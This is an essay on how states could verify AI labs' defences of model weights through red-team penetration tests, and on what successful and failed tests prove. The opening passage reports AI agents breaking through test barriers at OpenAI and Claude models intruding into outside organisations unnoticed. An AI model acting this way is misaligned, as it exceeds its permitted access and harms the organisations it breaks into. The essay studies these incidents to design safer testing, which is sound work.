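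AISI (2026) has since concluded that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. A verifier would therefore need to put its agents behind a barrier that permits connections only to agreed targets, and add a second barrier of a different design in case they break through the first, as agents did at OpenAI. A person could approve each new target. These controls would slow the agents and rule out many of the routes through suppliers that a real attacker would use. Until agents become more reliable, a sensible compromise would be to use them on replicas and inside the lab's own network, and leave the testing of suppliers and employees to people.

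When something goes wrong, joint logs can help establish who did it. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their incidents on the day they compared evidence, because the same stolen credentials, server name and storage account appeared in both investigations. But logs are much worse at showing that nothing else happened. Two of the three organisations that Claude models had broken into had not noticed (Anthropic had not yet reached the third). Anthropic's search of about 141,000 runs also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic (2026) disclosed later. So a verifier could honestly report every violation it knew about and still miss some.

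### Successful tests as political weapons

A successful test gives the verifier proof that its rival can't protect a dangerous technology. The verifier could leak the result during a trade dispute, cite it as a reason to leave the agreement, or argue that it has to destroy models the host can't guard. In December 1998 the head of the UN inspectors reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully, and the United States and Britain began bombing the next day. They presented the report as grounds for force, while critics thought it was a pretext.

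Even minor test results can become political. Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says ‘Hacking Attempt’ Was Just a Phishing Test* reported that the chairman of the Michigan Democrats admitted a "misstep" over the 2018 phishing test and, in the same statement, attacked the Trump administration for failing to crack down on foreign interference in elections.

The two governments could agree to say nothing in public until the lab has repaired the flaw and the team has tried the route again. The announcement would then report a repair as well as a break-in. However, other members of the agreement would not know for months that a thief could get into the lab. The manufacturer of a flawed product would still need to know about the flaw at once. Secrets of this kind also leak, as the findings of the security reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic did.

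It would probably help more to agree in advance on what happens after a successful test. The treaty could say that a successful test is not a violation but requires the host to repair the flaw by a deadline and accept a retest. The host would be in breach only if it missed the deadline. If each state tested the other in the same year, both might also have embarrassing results they wanted kept secret. These measures would not stop a government that had already decided to leave the treaty, but they would make a test result a less convincing excuse to everybody else.

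### Safer tests are less realistic

Most safeguards against misunderstanding give somebody information that a real attacker would keep from them. If the host's defenders got the key to the markers, their software could identify and block the red team's traffic. Even without the key, they might learn to look for connections that carry unexplained random characters. Each official who can open a sealed notice might also drop a hint to the lab. The states therefore have to choose who can recognise the test while it is going on.

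| Who can recognise the test | After an alarm | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's defenders | They can identify the red team immediately | Low: they can also watch for it and block it |
| The control group and a few senior officials | They can check for themselves and calm others down | Fairly high, unless one of them tips off the defenders |
| Only the referee | The host has to ask, which might take hours | High, if the markers don't stand out |
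| Nobody on the host's side or outside it | The host has to rely on the verifier's word | Highest, but with the greatest risk of escalation |

A mixture of the middle two looks best. The control group would know that a test was under way, but only the referee would hold the key to the markers, and senior officials would see the sealed notice only in an emergency. This makes the test somewhat less realistic. A team that captures the flag despite carrying markers has still shown that the lab is vulnerable, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the lab is secure, because the defenders may simply have spotted the markers.

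The verifier could check whether the lab's defenders have learned to recognise the markers by sending the lab harmless traffic and marking half of it. If the defenders blocked 40 of 100 marked connections and only 5 of 100 unmarked ones, they would almost certainly be recognising the markers. The traffic would have to look slightly suspicious, because otherwise the defenders would have no reason to block any of it.

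### Whether invited testing lowers tension

Intelligence services already break into each other's networks, and a state that discovers an intrusion has to guess its purpose. An invited test replaces some of that guesswork with a known team, an agreed purpose and an end date. It also gives the two governments practice at calling each other about a cyber incident when little is at stake. A military precedent is the 1986 agreement in which European states, the United States and Canada promised to give at least 42 days' notice of large exercises, and to invite observers to the biggest, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion.

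The main objection is that the verifier's other hackers would keep spying as before, and the tests would give the host one more possible explanation for every intrusion it found. A state can also use an announced exercise as cover for preparing an attack. In February 2022 Russia said that its troops in Belarus were there for joint manoeuvres, and it invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus, four days after the manoeuvres were due to end. If trust shapes how leaders interpret an intrusion, as Buchanan argues, a deeply suspicious host may see even an invited red team as scouting for a later attack.

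This objection is strong if the agreement covers only the tests. It would be weaker if both states also promised not to break into the tested labs at any other time, because any intrusion without a marker or sealed notice would then be either a third party's work or a violation. The intelligence services would resist giup such valuable targets, and some of their intrusions would go unnoticed. Still, a service would take a greater political risk with each break-in if it expected its rival to check every detected intrusion against the referee's records.

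## What a successful test proves

The imaginary lab claimed that 40 attackers with $2 million, 12 weeks and no inside help could not capture the flag. If a red team working within those limits captures it in week nine, and the referee confirms that the team's blocks match, the claim is false, however many audits the lab has passed.

A successful test also shows that anyone with at least the same skills, tools, money and time, starting from the same position, could have copied a file of that size from the same place. The weaker the team, the more attackers this includes. If ten people with $1 million, roughly RAND's OC3, get the flag out, the lab falls short of SL3 and therefore of SL4 and SL5.

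"At least as capable" is imprecise because attackers can't be neatly ranked from weak to strong. If the team used a zero-day from the verifier's private stock, a larger service without that flaw might have failed. Luck also matters. If the claim had allowed the attackers a 5% chance of success, one capture would not strictly refute it, but it would still be strong evidence against it. A capture is 16 times as likely at a lab where the team succeeds 80% of the time as at one where it succeeds 5%.

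If the team produces the file, the host will find it hard to deny the capture, because nobody can guess a terabyte of random numbers. By contrast, experts can argue for months about how serious an audit finding is. The host can still dispute how the team got the file. The verifier's spies might have had a way into the lab for three years before the test, or might have paid an employee. The lab would be insecure in either case, but the capture would not refute a claim that the lab could withstand a 12-week attack without inside help. The host can therefore reasonably ask for a full account of the route and check it against its own logs.

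### Theft, broken promises and other labs

A captured flag shows that a thief could have taken the weights, but it doesn't show that anyone did. The route may have opened only a month before the test, or nobody else may have found it. Red teams do sometimes find signs that someone else got in earlier. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red teams against American organisations and publishes some of the results. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test in which the team entered a critical infrastructure organisation through a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a web server, which somebody had left there earlier. The defenders hadn't known about it and thought it probably dated from a programme that invited outsiders to look for flaws. If a red team found something similar at an AI lab, the two states would need a separate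 investigation into who had used it.

If the agreement requires particular measures, such as installing security updates within two weeks, a lab can comply fully and still lose the flag to a zero-day. To judge whether the lab kept such an agreement, how the team got in matters more than whether it captured the flag. CISA (2024) describes a 2023 test of a large federal agency that had left a known flaw in a web server unpatched for three months. After the red team reported the flaw, the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. That would break a promise to patch within two weeks, even if the team had got no further.

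A successful penetration test does not show that the lab is less secure than its competitors. To judge that, the verifier needs to know how often similar teams get into similar organisations.

### When the attackers had help

A host that loses its flag will probably say that the attackers had an unfair advantage. Pentagon officials in charge of some weapons questioned test results for this reason in interviews for *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. They said the testers had more information and access than a real adversary would have. Test organisations and NSA officials dismissed the complaint. They said that real adversaries don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information and access let testers imitate moderate to advanced attackers more closely.

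Whether giving the testers help makes a test unrealistic depends on the attacker it is meant to represent. Giving them a network diagram may be a fair substitute for a year of spying by an intelligence service, but it makes the test a poor imitation of an attack by a criminal gang. Nobody has a reliable way to convert such help into the effort an attacker would need to get the same advantage, so the states should report the help alongside the result. For example, "Starting from an ordinary employee's account, the team captured the flag in three weeks" is true no matter how hard it is to get such an account.

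A capture from an assumed-breach start is still serious, though the host may reply that getting the account is the hard part. In the infrastructure test, CISA's team sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people. One of them ran two malicious files, but a technical control that the team hadn't known about stopped the attack. At the federal agency, one user fell for a phishing message and the team got in. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting an account and a 60% chance of reaching the flag from there, the whole attack has a 30% chance of success. A state that can recruit an insider raises the chance of getting an account towards 100%, so the host has to rely on stopping the attacker between the account and the flag.

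Help can also go to the defenders. CISA's team reported the web shell immediately because it was dangerous, and the warning prompted the organisation's defenders to search for intruders. Over several weeks they removed the team from all but four machines, but the team still reached some of the organisation's sensitive systems. Eventually the organisers told the defenders to watch without blocking anything, so that the test could continue. The team gained its access before that order despite defenders who had been tipped off, but any access it first gained afterwards only shows what an attacker can do when nobody tries to stop it. The record of a verifier-run test should therefore date every step and every piece of help, including help to the defenders.

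### How often serious tests succeed

The published figures suggest that good red teams usually get far into their targets' systems, but few of them include the number of flags captured. The Bank of England (2025) analysed 13 CBEST assessments of British financial firms and counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. It did not say how many teams reached their objectives or how many tactics failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The tactics also vary in importance, from collecting employees' names online to taking over privileged accounts. The weaknesses were often basic, such as passwords kept in spreadsheets and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. The Bank's review of the previous round found many of the same problems, and also found that some firms detected the red team but couldn't contain it.

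CISA's reports give more detail about fewer cases. At the federal agency, the team took over the network that managed the agency's Windows computers and reached its most sensitive servers. It then crossed into the networks of partner organisations. The defenders had not noticed the intrusion after five months, when the team told them about it. In the infrastructure test, the team gained similar control about two weeks after getting in but never found a path to the network that held the industrial equipment.

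The third case shows how much a simple success-or-failure result can leave out. In 2022 a CISA team spent three months inside a large infrastructure organisation with mature defences. According to CISA (2023), the team moved between several sites and got next to the sensitive business systems. Multifactor authentication prompts kept it out of one, and it ran out of time to carry out a workable plan against another. The Record's *CISA red-teamed a 'large critical infrastructure organization' and didn't get caught* (2023) called this only a moderate success. If the flag had been in either of those two systems, the official result would have been a failed attack. Yet the organisation never noticed the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

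CISA chooses which tests to publish based partly on what they can teach, so these cases probably look worse than average. CISA also says that gaining access to an organisation's central directory of accounts is "not unusual" in its tests. That remark is better evidence because it covers the unpublished tests too.

The defence figures are larger but measure something slightly different. GAO found that nearly all the major weapon programmes that underwent operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that an adversary could use to compromise the mission. In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control. Testers mostly had a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. These results largely predate the Pentagon's reforms.

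The more recent *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) lists 6 of the 12 systems assessed that year as survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. That may be progress, but 12 systems are too few to be sure, since the result is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%. The rating also covers threats other than hacking, although cyber weaknesses were the main reason systems fell short. And it measures whether a system can keep doing its job under attack, which is an easier standard than keeping a file secret, because a warship can still fight after an attacker has copied its data.

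In 2022, DOT&E wrote that years of its assessments had borne out the assumption that adversaries had already breached the Pentagon's networks.

These figures don't measure how likely a good red team is to capture a flag at a frontier AI lab. Labs have more to protect than most of these organisations, and a lab built to the draft SL5 standard would be a much harder target. But few people would be surprised if a red team captured a flag at a lab around SL3.

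### Telling two breached labs apart

An expected result can still refute a claim, but it is a poor way to compare labs. Suppose a red team captures the flag at 95% of badly defended labs and 80% of well-defended ones. If a verifier initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be either, a capture should raise its estimate that the lab is badly defended only from 50% to 54%.

If the same 40-person team attacks two labs under the same rules and gets the flag out of both, the verifier can learn more about each lab's security from how the attack unfolded than from the fact that it succeeded.

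| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to capture | 9 days | 11 weeks |
| Team's spending | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
| Way in | A published flaw the lab had not patched | A zero-day in the lab's remote-access software |
| Defenders' response | None until the control group told them | Found the team in week 7 and removed it from most machines |
| While the flag was leaving | No alarm | An alarm, but too late to stop the copy |

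Both labs failed to uphold the claim, but very different attackers threaten them. The Lab A test took forty people nine days, which is as much labour as ten people working for 36 days. An OC3 group could probably have robbed Lab A, so its result is almost certainly incompatible with SL3. The same work at Lab B would take ten people about ten months, and they would also need a zero-day and more money than RAND's OC3 attackers have, so Lab B's result is compatible with SL3.

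Time is the easiest of these to measure, and a difference of weeks matters because a longer attack gives defenders more chances to notice it. If they have a 10% chance of spotting an intruder each week, an attacker who needs one week escapes notice 90% of the time, while one who needs 11 weeks does so only 31% of the time. A difference of hours or days matters less. As a Pentagon test official told GAO, an adversary who can spend months or years on a target won't care whether a password takes hours or days to break.

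Luck also affects how long the team takes to break in. Even if two labs were equally secure and the team had the same constant chance of success every day, it would break into one at least eight times as fast as the other in about one comparison out of five. So the verifier shouldn't rank labs by time alone. How the team got in depends less on luck, because a lab that has left a published flaw unfixed has made a mistake that many attackers could find.

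Cost is a problem for a different reason, since only the verifier knows what its tools cost. An intelligence service that discovered a zero-day years ago might count it as free. It would be better to record the kind of tool. The Pentagon already sorts attackers into four tiers, from "nascent" ones with little organised ability to "advanced" ones who can run long, complex operations. In the test reports that GAO reviewed, the tools and techniques were rated nascent to moderate. Some testers looked up default passwords on the internet, and a capture made that way is more worrying than one that needed the best tools available.

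Detection may be the most useful measure for model weights, because the thief has to move so much data. In the infrastructure test, CISA's team tried to send out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data. The organisation's systems probably blocked the first attempt, so the team split the data into blocks of 100 megabytes and got them all out. Hours later, the organisation cut off the address the team was using. That was too late to save a gigabyte, but a terabyte is a thousand times larger, and the same response would have saved most of it on a slow enough connection.

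Defenders can notice signs of an intrusion and still fail to stop it. At the federal agency, system administrators spent weeks looking into strange network traffic that the red team had caused, but never told the security team. GAO described a weapon system whose intrusion alarm worked correctly, but operators ignored it because it was always "red". The verifier should therefore record when the first alarm sounded, when a person understood it, and when somebody acted on it.

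CISA also measures how noticeable an intruder's actions must be before anyone reacts. Towards the end of the infrastructure test, its team carried out 13 deliberately noticeable actions, including scanning the network, creating new administrator accounts and showing fake ransomware on employees' screens. Only two of the nine users who saw the ransomware reported it. A verifier's team could do something similar after capturing the flag, since two labs that both missed the theft might respond very differently to more noticeable actions.

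Comparing labs this way works best if the same team attacks all of them. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testers between assessments because new people bring new methods. Changing testers helps find flaws, but a lab that lasts longer against the second team may have faced a weaker team. The verifier could keep some of the same people on every team and change the rest.

### After the repair

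A capture shows that the claim was false on that day. The host will want to fix whatever the team used, and after the repair the result no longer shows whether the claim is true, since another route might be open. GAO gave a similar warning about its own findings, which described weapons as of a particular date and might no longer apply when the weapons entered service.

A flaw may remain even after someone has planned a repair. In one weapon test, the programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but had not put it in place, which they blamed on a contractor. At the organisation with the web shell, the security team had known about the underlying flaw and had set up a firewall to protect against it, but the firewall was only monitoring traffic, not blocking it.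 The Bank of England advises firms to check that their fixes work.

The federal agency made broader changes. It rebuilt whole groups of servers, removed more than 30% of its service accounts (the accounts that software uses) and changed most of the remaining passwords. Repairs like these probably close some routes that the red team never tried, whereas a single patch closes only one route. An old result is also still some evidence of a lab's habits. If a lab's engineers left passwords in a shared folder last year, they may well do it again.

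The retest within six months will show whether the old route still works, and therefore whether the host has kept its promise to fix it. To learn whether another 40 people could find a different route in 12 weeks, the verifier has to run the full test again.

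## Why a failed test says little about the strongest attackers

Suppose the lab repairs its defences and the 40 attackers return on another secret date, but this time their 12 weeks run out before they reach the flag. The result shows only that one team couldn't get in during one period, though the host will want to announce that its lab is secure. The failed attempt is very weak evidence about whether the lab could keep out an OC5 attacker, the thousand-person state operation at the top of RAND's scale.

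### Why nobody can observe security

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a theft would show a system was insecure, but going without one so far doesn't show that it is secure. A lab whose weights haven't been stolen may still lose them later. Herley reports using a six-letter lowercase password at a major online shop for 15 years without incident. Most security guidance would call that password too weak, and those 15 years can't refute the guidance, because someone may still guess the password.

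According to this argument, to call a lab secure is to say that a certain bad outcome will never happen. Nobody can observe that something will never happen, so no observation can show that a lab is secure, although a single theft can show that it is insecure. It follows that nobody can refute the claim that a lab is *in*secure, because that would require observing that it is secure.

That last step could cause trouble under a treaty, because a government looking for an excuse to leave can say that its rival's labs are open to theft, and no number of failed tests will prove it wrong.

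Herley considers several ways around this problem. One is to define security as meeting a list of design goals, which an inspector can check. But a lab could meet every goal and still lose its weights to an attack the list doesn't cover. Another is to claim that theft *cannot* happen, rather than that it won't. This claim is stronger, but nobody can confirm it by observation either.

A mathematical proof of security depends on assumptions about what attackers can do. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, point out that a proof guarantees properties of a mathematical model of a system, whereas thieves attack the real one. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 8,700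 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, which showed among other things that the system kept secrets from programs that shouldn't see them. Four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in a processor's timing. The proof had not required the system's timing to be independent of its secrets, which turned out to be necessary.

To be refutable, a claim that the weights will be stolen has to name a period. "Someone will eventually steal the weights" can never be refuted, but "someone will steal the weights by 30 June" can be checked on 1 July. The claim also has to specify the attacker. Herley objects to phrases such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" because whenever an attack fails, a critic can say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. The bounded claim about 40 attackers specifies both the period and the attacker, so a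 test can refute it.

But the verifier cares about the bounded claim mainly as a guide to whether a hostile state could take the weights. Harack and colleagues write that inspectors usually handle negative claims like this by concentrating on the sites and objects a state has declared and searching separately for any it left out. Inspectors also rely on the limited supply of some ingredients. If a state can account for 98% of its AI chips, any secret project can use only the other 2%. In penetration testing, by contrast, nobody knows how many ways into a lab there are, so the red team can't say what share of them it has ruled out.

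The verifier therefore has to reason from one kind of attacker to another, and the best it can get is a probability.

### What one failed test is worth

Suppose 100 labs look equally secure to the verifier, but only 20 could withstand an OC5 attacker. The verifier sends the same kind of red team to each lab, and the team captures the flag at 30% of the insecure labs and none of the secure ones. It therefore succeeds at 24 of the 80 insecure labs and fails at the other 56, as well as at all 20 secure labs. Of these 76 failed tests, 20 (26%) come from secure labs. A failed test therefore raises the verifier's estimate of the chance that a lab is secure from 20% to only 26%.

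The 30% in this example is the test power, which means the probability that the test succeeds if the lab is in fact insecure against the attacker in question. If P is the verifier's initial belief that the lab can withstand that attacker, and q is the test power, then its belief after a failed test should be

P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q))

| Test power (q) | Insecure labs, out of 80, where the attack fails | Belief after a failed test, starting from 0.20 | Starting from 0.50 |
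|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 56 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either number for an AI lab. A starting belief of 0.20 is probably generous for today's labs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and the leading labs seem to be at around SL3. Böhme argues that we have to assume any sufficiently large software system contains exploitable flaws. That is a good reason for a low P, but not a P of zero, because a lab with flawed software could still stop the thief some other way, such as by physically limiting how fast data can leave. A starting belief of 0.20 might suit a lab recently built to the draft SL5 standard.

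A failed test multiplies the odds that the lab is secure by 1/(1 − q), whatever those odds were beforehand, so two governments that disagree about P can still agree about the strength of the evidence. At a power (q) of 0.05, the odds rise by about 5%. At 0.30 they rise by 43%, and at 0.90 they become ten times as high. Raising the probability that the lab is secure from 0.20 to 0.95 requires multiplying the odds by 76, which a single failed test can do only if its power is nearly 0.99.

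The evidence from a successful test doesn't depend on q in this way. If the 40 attackers capture the flag, the verifier's confidence that the lab can withstand OC5 should fall to nearly zero, even if the test had only a 5% chance of succeeding.

The test's power also depends on which attacker the verifier is worried about. Suppose the 40-person team would capture the flag at 90% of the labs that an OC3 crime syndicate could rob, but at only 5% of the labs that *only* a top-priority state operation (OC5) could rob. If the verifier initially gave the lab a 0.50 chance of keeping out the syndicate, a failed test raises that to 0.91. If it already thought the lab could keep out everyone below OC5, and gave it a 0.20 chance of keeping out OC5 as well, the same failed test raises that chance only to 0.21. The host could therefore truthfully call the result strong evidence of security even though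 it is almost worthless to a verifier worried about OC5 attackers.

### Why the power is low against OC5

Ten testers working for 12 weeks put in about 2.3 person-years, compared with about nine for the 40 attackers and 2,000 for a two-year OC5 operation.

We can roughly estimate how this affects the test's power by assuming that every person-year has the same small chance of finding a way in. If 2,000 person-years give an OC5 attacker a 90% chance of getting the weights, the ten testers have about a 0.3% chance and the 40 attackers about a 1% chance.

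I would treat those figures as too low, because the assumption is unfair to small teams.

A team usually finds more in its first person-year of work than in its thousandth. An intelligence service can also use tools that its other staff spent years developing, and that work doesn't count towards the 12 weeks. If 200 person-years were enough for a 90% chance of success, the power of the 40-person test would be about 10%. So a power of 0.05 is plausible for an ordinary test, 0.30 would need a very good team, and 0.90 is hard to imagine against OC5 without a different kind of test.

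Extra time alone wouldn't fix this, because the rules forbid some attacks. The red team may not bribe, blackmail or threaten anyone. It can't plant an employee four years in advance, or tamper with a chip before it leaves the factory. Thiergart and colleagues divide the defences in their draft SL5 standard into five groups, covering networks, buildings, machines, staff and supply chains. The measures include interviews with the referees of people in the most sensitive jobs, shielding against radio signals that leak from equipment, and inspections for counterfeit parts. A team working remotely from Beijing will test the network defences and some of the machines, but little of the rest.

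These exclusions limit the test's power. Suppose an OC5 attacker could steal from 80 of the 100 labs, but only 32 of those have a weakness the red team is allowed to use. Even a perfect team with unlimited time would fail at the other 48, so the power can't exceed 32/80, or 0.40.

The Pentagon's security tests of its weapons show how testers can miss ways in. In one assessment that GAO reviewed, the system kept out remote users satisfactorily but not insiders or "near-siders", people without an account who can physically reach the equipment, such as visitors touring a ship. Testers working only remotely would have failed to get into that system, even though a visitor could have. Another weapon relied on its contractor's company network, which the testers weren't allowed to attack. None of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. Testers short of time look for the easiest way in and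 leave the others unexplored. GAO concluded that the flaws the Pentagon knew about were probably a small fraction of the total.

The Pentagon test office's report for the 2018 fiscal year described cases in which red teams were finding it harder to get into military systems, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The office welcomed this but did not conclude that the systems would also keep out foreign states. It judged that the defences weren't improving faster than adversaries' abilities, and that its red teams still fell short of the most advanced attackers. The red teams may have improved in the eight years since, but attackers have improved too.

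Far more people have attacked web browsers than will ever be invited to attack a lab's weight store. About 3.5 billion people use Google Chrome, and Google has a highly regarded team looking for flaws. Yet at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, as Böhme recounts, one man, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Very capable people had searched for years and missed the flaws he used.

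### Repeating the test

Because one failed test is weak evidence, a verifier might run more. Five failed tests, each with a power of 0.30, would raise the verifier's belief that the lab is secure from 0.20 to 0.60, and 13 would raise it above 0.95. If each test had a power of 0.05, it would take 85 failed tests to pass 0.95.

A verifier that doesn't want to guess P can ask instead how high the chance of a breach could be, given that every attempt so far has failed. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The highest value left is

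1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After one failed test this upper limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. After five it is 45%, and after ten it is still about 26%. Getting it down to 5% takes 59 failed tests. At one full test a year, that would take 59 years, and by then the lab would have replaced everything the early tests examined. Even at a 5% chance per attempt, a thief who could make ten attempts would have a 40% chance of getting in at least once. The limit also applies only to attackers like the red team, so it isn't direct evidence about OC5.

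Both calculations also assume that the tests are independent, so that each new team has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. But real teams may all miss the same weakness, because they may share training and tools and will work under the same list of forbidden methods. If the lab's only weakness is an engineer who would take a bribe, and the rules forbid offering one, the fifth team will do no better than the first.

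In the extreme case, all five teams share one blind spot, so if the first fails, the rest will too. The verifier's belief then stays at 0.26, where the first test left it. If the verifier thinks this extreme case and full independence are equally likely, five failures raise it to 0.37. If the rules allow the team to exploit weaknesses at only 32 of the 80 insecure labs, the verifier's belief can't rise above 0.29, however many tests fail.

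*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a similar problem for safety software, such as the programs that shut down a nuclear reactor. It considers how much confidence an assessor can justify after a long series of error-free runs, if the assessor has some doubt that the runs are independent. In one example, the assessor starts 75% confident that the software fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. As error-free runs accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the software meets a looser target, one error in 10,000 uses, rises at first and then falls. A very long record without errors may mean that the software is excellent, but it may also mean that the tests were too easy or that whoever checked the results was missing errors.

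If the software might have no faults, confidence levels off below certainty rather than eventually falling. Under Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who is initially 70% sure that the software has no faults, and who gives a 10% chance to the runs being positively correlated, can't justify more than about 87.5% confidence, however many clean runs follow. This limit is deliberately cautious. It is the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's initial beliefs, and a less pessimistic assessor could reasonably end up higher. States will run far fewer tests than software engineers do, so they are more likely to run out of tests than to reach the point where further clean tests lower confidence.

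### Too many failures

A long run of failed attacks can be suspicious in itself. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows why with the example of a Roman pot dug up in Britain. A laboratory test for whether the clay is British or Italian is wrong 30% of the time, so the archaeologists repeat it. But 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test come out "British" 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. At first, each "British" result makes a British origin more likely. After five in a row, further "British" results make it less likely, because an ordinary British pot would probably have produced an "Italian" result by then. The archaeologists should increasingly suspect the additive, in which case the results are no evidence of where the pot was made.

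The same thing happens when witnesses pick a suspect out of a police line-up. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, a court can't be 95% sure of guilt, however many witnesses agree. Gunn and colleagues mention a similar ancient Jewish rule, under which the court acquitted if all the judges in a capital case voted to convict.

A penetration test can go wrong in a similar way if someone in the control group keeps warning the defenders. Suppose the team would capture the flag 20% of the time at a good lab and 60% of the time at a bad one, and the verifier considers the two equally likely. Suppose also a 5% chance that the host has rigged the whole series so that the team always fails. After five failures in a row, the verifier should be 86% confident that the lab is good. Its confidence should drop to 75% after ten failures and 55% after 20. Without the chance of rigging, it would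 be 99.9% confident after ten. A bad lab has more reason to cheat than a good one, so the real drop would probably be steeper.

The verifier's confidence drops only because even the good lab in this example sometimes loses its flag. If a secure lab never loses its flag, as in the earlier calculations, the verifier should expect a long run of failed tests from it, and rigging only stops the verifier's confidence from rising further.

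Gunn and colleagues' last example comes from cryptography. Software often checks whether a large number is prime by running a quick test many times. Each run wrongly accepts a number that isn't prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 runs should reduce the risk to at most one in 2¹²⁸. But there is a far larger chance, about one in four trillion over a month, that a stray memory error has damaged the program so that it accepts every number, and more runs can't reduce that risk. Similarly, a verifier that thinks there is a 5% chance that the host is rigging the tests should spend its next million dollars on catching the rigging rather than on an eleventh attack.

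### What a reported failure may hide

So far the calculations have taken for granted that everyone knows how hard the team tried and what it achieved. In reality, only the verifier's own people know. When they report that they didn't capture the flag, there are three possibilities:

- The team used everything it had and failed.
- The team left its best tools at home, to avoid revealing them to the host.
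- The team got in and said nothing, so that its service could come back later for the real weights.

A verifier's best effort might have a power of 0.90 against the attacker in question. If its team makes that effort and fails to break in, belief in the lab's security should rise from 0.20 to 0.71. If the team holds back its best tools and the power falls to 0.30, the same failure should raise belief only to 0.26.

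Now suppose the team makes its best effort but hides half of its successes. Of the 80 insecure labs, it gets into 72 and reports only 36. Outsiders hear of 64 failures: 20 at secure labs, 8 real failures at insecure labs, and 36 successes reported as failures. Since 20 of those 64 labs are secure, an outsider who hears of a failure should put the probability that the lab is secure at 0.31, compared with 0.71 if the team reported honestly.

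A reported failure should also make outsiders more suspicious that the team held back its best tools, since a team that holds back fails much more often. If they initially put the chance of holding back at 50%, a failure should raise their estimate to 73%.

The figure of one half is arbitrary, and the true share would depend on what the verifier wanted. A government looking for a reason to denounce its rival would report every success, while one that mainly wanted the weights might report none. Hiding a success would also be fairly easy, because under the rules described earlier, a capture counts only when the team presents the flag to the referee, which it doesn't have to do. The team could reach the machine that holds the flag, note the route and leave without copying the flag, since copying it might set off an alarm.

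How much this matters depends on who is relying on the result.

| Who is judging | What they know | Belief after a reported failure, starting from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency that ran the attack | Its real effort and result | 0.71 if it tried its best and failed; close to 0 if it hid a success |
| The verifier's diplomats and political leaders | What the agency tells them | Between 0.31 and 0.71, depending on how far they trust the agency |
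| The host | Its own logs, but not which tools the team left at home | About 0.31, or more if its logs would have shown a break-in |
| Other members of the agreement | The one-page result | About 0.31 |

The test exists mainly to inform the verifier, which is also in the best position to interpret a failed test. Its agency knows whether the team held back and can discount the result accordingly. But the agency may hide a success even from the rest of its own government, and the verifier's diplomats might then assure other states that the lab is safe.

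The host could suffer more from a misleading result. If it takes the failed test at face value, it may put off expensive repairs while the verifier keeps a working route to the host's weights. Logs that show no intrusion are some reassurance, but the attackers who could get into a well-defended lab are also the most likely to leave no trace in them.

Other members see only the published result. The referee's check of the captured file proves a success, but they have no such proof of a failure. A signed statement that the team made its best effort wouldn't help much, since a team that had held back or hidden a success would be just as willing to sign it.

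## Ways to make a failed test more informative

The two governments can raise a test's power by giving the red team some of the advantages of a top intelligence service. They can also estimate the power, for example by planting weaknesses and counting how many the team finds.

### Starting the test inside the lab

In an assumed-breach test, the host gives the red team on the first day something that a state might take years to obtain, such as an employee's account or a map of the network. This can make a failed test much more informative. In the earlier example, an OC5 attacker could steal the weights from 80 of 100 labs, but only 32 of those had a weakness that the rules let the red team use. Suppose that 30 of the other 48 would lose their weights to anybody who recruited an engineer. A team that starts with an engineer's account doesn't need to recruit one, so it could steal the weights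 from those 30 labs too, for a total of 62. If a perfect team fails from that start, the verifier's belief that the lab is secure should rise from 0.20 to 0.53, compared with 0.29 if the team fails from outside.

Network plans and source code mostly save attackers time. If the 40 attackers would otherwise spend eight of their 12 weeks working out how the lab's systems fit together, good plans triple the time they have for the attack. AISI tested its own systems with inside knowledge. Over two weeks, its engineers and security staff used frontier AI models to search a staging copy of its research platform (a duplicate for trying out changes) for setup mistakes. They found several, including a previously unknown impersonation flaw.

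The host can even supply a substitute for a zero-day. Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits (an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw) for the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They concluded that any serious attacker can get an affordable one for almost any target, and suggested that defenders assume attackers are already inside and design systems to contain them. The control group could therefore give the team control of the lab's firewall, as if the team had used a zero-day against it. The test then loses less power if the verifier's service holds back its real zero-days.

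| The team starts with | What a real attacker would need | What a failed test then supports |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary engineer's account | A recruited or deceived employee | One disloyal engineer can't take the weights alone |
| Control of the firewall | A zero-day | The inner defences hold when the outer ones fall |
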